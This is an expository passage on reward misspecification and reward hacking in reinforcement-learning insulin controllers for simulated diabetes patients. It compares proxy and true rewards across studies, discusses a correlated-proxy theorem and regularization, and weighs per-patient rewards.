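Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxy rewards across four environments, including Fox and colleagues' version of the glucose simulator. In the glucose task, the proxy is glycemic risk and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment, which counts insulin at $0.32 a unit and emergency visits for low glucose at $1,350 each. This true reward reflects the view of a patient with little money, who might prefer the cheapest treatment to the least risky one.

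They then trained policies with neural networks of different sizes. Larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose more than smaller ones did, but they gave more insulin and made treatment more expensive overall. The true reward fell gradually as the networks grew, without the sudden change in behavior seen in some of the other environments.

Whether extra insulin pays for itself depends on the patient. One emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Suppose a policy uses 10% more insulin than a patient's usual daily total. In adult#005, who needs 68.3 units a day, the extra insulin costs about $800 a year, so it must prevent one visit every 1.7 years to break even. In child#003, who needs 16.0 units a day, it costs about $190 a year and must prevent one visit every 7.2 years. The same percentage increase in insulin and the same reduction in visits could therefore save money for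 the child and lose money for the adult. Pan and colleagues do not name the virtual patients they used, so their results cannot confirm this.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the roles. Their true reward measures the patient's health, while their proxy gives priority to reducing what the insulin costs. They compared policies trained on each reward with a base policy, which represents ordinary acceptable behavior. They also tried regularization, a penalty for departing from the base policy. These are the median true rewards over five training seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method:

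| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599,000 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for different doses | −74,800 |
| Base policy | −72,600 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for different states and doses | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43,400 |

Training on the proxy alone made the true reward about eight times worse than the base policy's. A difficult patient cannot explain this result, because the policy trained on the true reward achieved much better control. The result is consistent with a proxy that was wrong from the start.

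The cost proxy and the termination penalty can both lead to high glucose from too little insulin. With the termination penalty, a more thorough search would eventually find that adolescent#002 does better with insulin, because the reward favors giving it. The same search with the cost proxy would find more ways to save on insulin at the expense of health. Checking whether the true reward rises or falls as training improves can therefore help distinguish a learning problem from a wrong reward.

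The weaker version of regularization penalizes doses that differ from those the base policy would give in the same situation. Small differences incur almost no penalty, but their effects add up. If every dose is 10% too small, a patient misses a tenth of the daily total, which under the 1800 rule raises glucose by 180 mg/dL whatever the patient's TDI. The actual rise would be smaller, partly because the kidneys remove glucose at high levels, but a persistent shortfall can still take glucose far outside the healthy range. The stronger version also penalizes differences in the resulting glucose levels and other conditions, so the penalty reflects the accumulated effect.

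With the stronger version, policies trained on the flawed proxy recovered 86% of the possible improvement over the base policy. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that nobody can make this choice when the true reward is unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues also give only one figure per method for the glucose task, so their results do not show whether the proxy worsened results equally for every patient.

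### How good a proxy is depends on the states a patient visits

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under behavior they are used to. Average speed, for example, is a good sign of smooth traffic when people drive normally. When a program optimized average speed in their traffic simulator, its cars blocked the on-ramps and made the cars behind them wait, so that traffic already on the highway could move faster.

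Their definition makes this idea precise. Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy, and let each have a mean m and a standard deviation σ over the states and doses that occur under the base policy. The proxy is r-correlated if:

E[ ((R̃ − m_R̃)/σ_R̃) · ((R − m_R)/σ_R) ] = r, with r > 0

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The average E weights each combination of state s and dose a by how often it occurs, with later steps counting for less:

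μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)·E[ Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s, a_t = a} ]

The term 1{…} equals one when the combination occurs at step t and zero otherwise. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In the glucose task, the two rewards are correlated under the base policy. A plausible reason is that an ordinary controller gives most of its insulin when glucose is high, so expensive steps tend to be unhealthy. A policy that gives very little insulin breaks this correlation because its steps are cheap but unhealthy.

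The definition implies that the correlation r depends on the patient as well as on the proxy and the base policy. This is an inference that Laidlaw and colleagues do not draw. The weights μ depend on which states occur, and those depend on how the patient's body responds to each dose. The same base policy therefore has different weights for different values of θ, which again stands for the patient's parameters. Pan and colleagues support part of this inference when they note that a policy's state distribution determines the correlation.

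An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a designer used to patients with high glucose chooses a proxy that rewards lower readings, while the true reward is the negative of glycemic risk. The same base policy gives patient A too little insulin and patient B too much, and each patient spends a quarter of the time at each of four glucose levels.

| | Glucose levels (mg/dL) | Glycemic risk at those levels | Correlation r |
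|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 140, 180, 220, 260 | 0.0, 3.5, 10.8, 20.0 | 0.98 |
| Patient B | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 37.7, 16.1, 5.7, 1.1 | −0.95 |
| Both together | All eight | All eight | −0.21 |

The proxy is almost perfect in patient A, but in patient B the same proxy, compared with the same true reward, rewards exactly the wrong changes and no longer meets the definition of a correlated proxy. A designer who had studied only patients like A would have had good reason to trust it. Pooling the patients gives a correlation of −0.21, which would reveal a problem but doesn't describe either patient accurately.

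Glycemic risk itself is much more reliable than this proxy because it rises when glucose is either too low or too high. Its correlation with long-term health could still vary between patients, since a steady 185 mg/dL gets a low risk score and some patients might spend most of their time at that level.

The theorem behind Laidlaw and colleagues' regularization shows what a lower correlation would cost. It gives a minimum for the improvement in true reward over the base policy:

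(gain in true reward)/σ_R ≥ (1/r)·[ (gain in proxy)/σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's states and doses differ from those of the base policy, and it is zero when they are the same. Suppose the proxy improves by one standard deviation and χ² is 1. The true reward must then improve by at least 0.63 standard deviations if r = 0.9, but the minimum falls to 0.27 if r = 0.5. If the policy also departs further from the base policy in the new patient, so that χ² is 2, the minimum at r = 0.5 is −0.45, and the theorem no longer rules out a drop in the true reward.

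A guarantee calculated for patient A therefore does not apply to patient B, whose r and χ² may both differ. A developer would need to know which states occur under the base policy in B. If the base policy is B's current treatment, ordinary glucose and insulin records would supply much of that information. Estimating r would also require a measure of the true reward for at least some of the record.

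The theorem also requires that the new policy never visit a state that the base policy does not, which matters for unfamiliar patients. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward in unvisited states, so the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad. If glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL in the training patients under the base policy, a proxy could correlate highly with health and still be completely wrong about severe lows. A more sensitive patient might be the first to reach them.

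Their own method guards against errors in the proxy by training for the worst case. It searches all reward functions that have a correlation of r with the proxy, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and changes the policy to improve that worst case. This protects against more errors than trusting a single proxy does, but it still needs a value for r. For the glucose task, they compared several values and chose 0.9 because it gave the best worst-case result. Since r is a training setting rather than a measured correlation, it cannot show how well insulin cost tracks health in any patient.

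Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true rewards for a policy from the first 1% of training and for the one that later earned the highest proxy reward, using 30 runs for each. The correlation was usually lower for the later policy but still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare two policies, a base policy and an optimized one, but neither comparison varies the patient.

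Measuring the correlation across patients would take little computation because it requires no training. A researcher could run each of the thirty simglucose patients under standard basal-bolus treatment, record both rewards at every step and calculate r for each patient. If the values were similar, designers could check a proxy on a few patients with some confidence. If r were low or negative in a handful of patients, those patients would be worth examining before training anything.

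### A separate reward for each patient

If a reward works for some patients and not for others, one option is to give each patient their own. The case for this is strongest when patients want different things. Two people with identical physiology may differ in how much they pay for insulin, how much they fear low glucose, or how much glucose variation they will accept in exchange for freedom at meals. Pan and colleagues' patient, who wants the cheapest treatment, has a different true reward from one whose insurer pays, and measuring their insulin sensitivity would not reveal that difference.

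The case for giving patients different rewards is weaker when they differ only in physiology. A glucose level of 50 mg/dL is dangerous for both child#003 and adult#005, even though one unit of insulin lowers the child's glucose about four times as much. The two patients need different doses, but they can share a reward that penalizes the same glucose levels. If a policy loses control of glucose because it doses for the wrong insulin sensitivity, changing the reward would not address the cause.

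Personal preferences would not have helped adolescent#002 much either. The reward already ranked normal glucose far above chronic high glucose, so a patient who stated that preference would not have changed it. The penalty or the limit of 1,000 mg/dL needed adjusting, and patients have no preferences about these technical settings.

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), whose controller learns a reward from examples that the patient has labelled, is the most direct attempt at personalization. A result from Laidlaw and colleagues helps to explain what such a reward can and cannot guarantee. If the learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then:

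r ≥ 1 − ε

With an error of 10% of the variance, the correlation is at least 0.9. If the labels come from the patient's own records, this bound holds for that patient's states, which avoids the problem of a proxy designed on somebody else. But the error is an average over the states in those records. Someone whose glucose has rarely been below 60 mg/dL will have labelled few such readings, and the learned reward could be badly wrong there without much effect on the average. Training offline on the patient's records limits this danger because it keeps the policy close to doses the patient has already received.

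The published tests do not settle whether personalization solves the problem. They use simulated feedback, so they measure how well the method recovers preferences that the researchers specified. Real patients' labels may conflict with their long-term interests. After a frightening low, for example, someone might label readings of 220 as comfortable and lower ones as worrying. A controller that learned this reward accurately would keep glucose high, so the reward would be a poor proxy even for the patient who supplied the labels.

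A stronger test would include not only patients of median weight but also child#005, adolescent#002 and others whose physiology has made shared methods perform poorly. It would also train controllers with a personal reward and a standard one under the same procedure, and compare them on outcomes that neither reward defines.

If each patient's policy maximizes a different reward, researchers cannot tell from scores of −5 and −8 which of two patients is better treated. Common measures, such as TIR and time below 54 mg/dL, therefore become more important, and researchers would have to decide how far a patient's preferences may override them.
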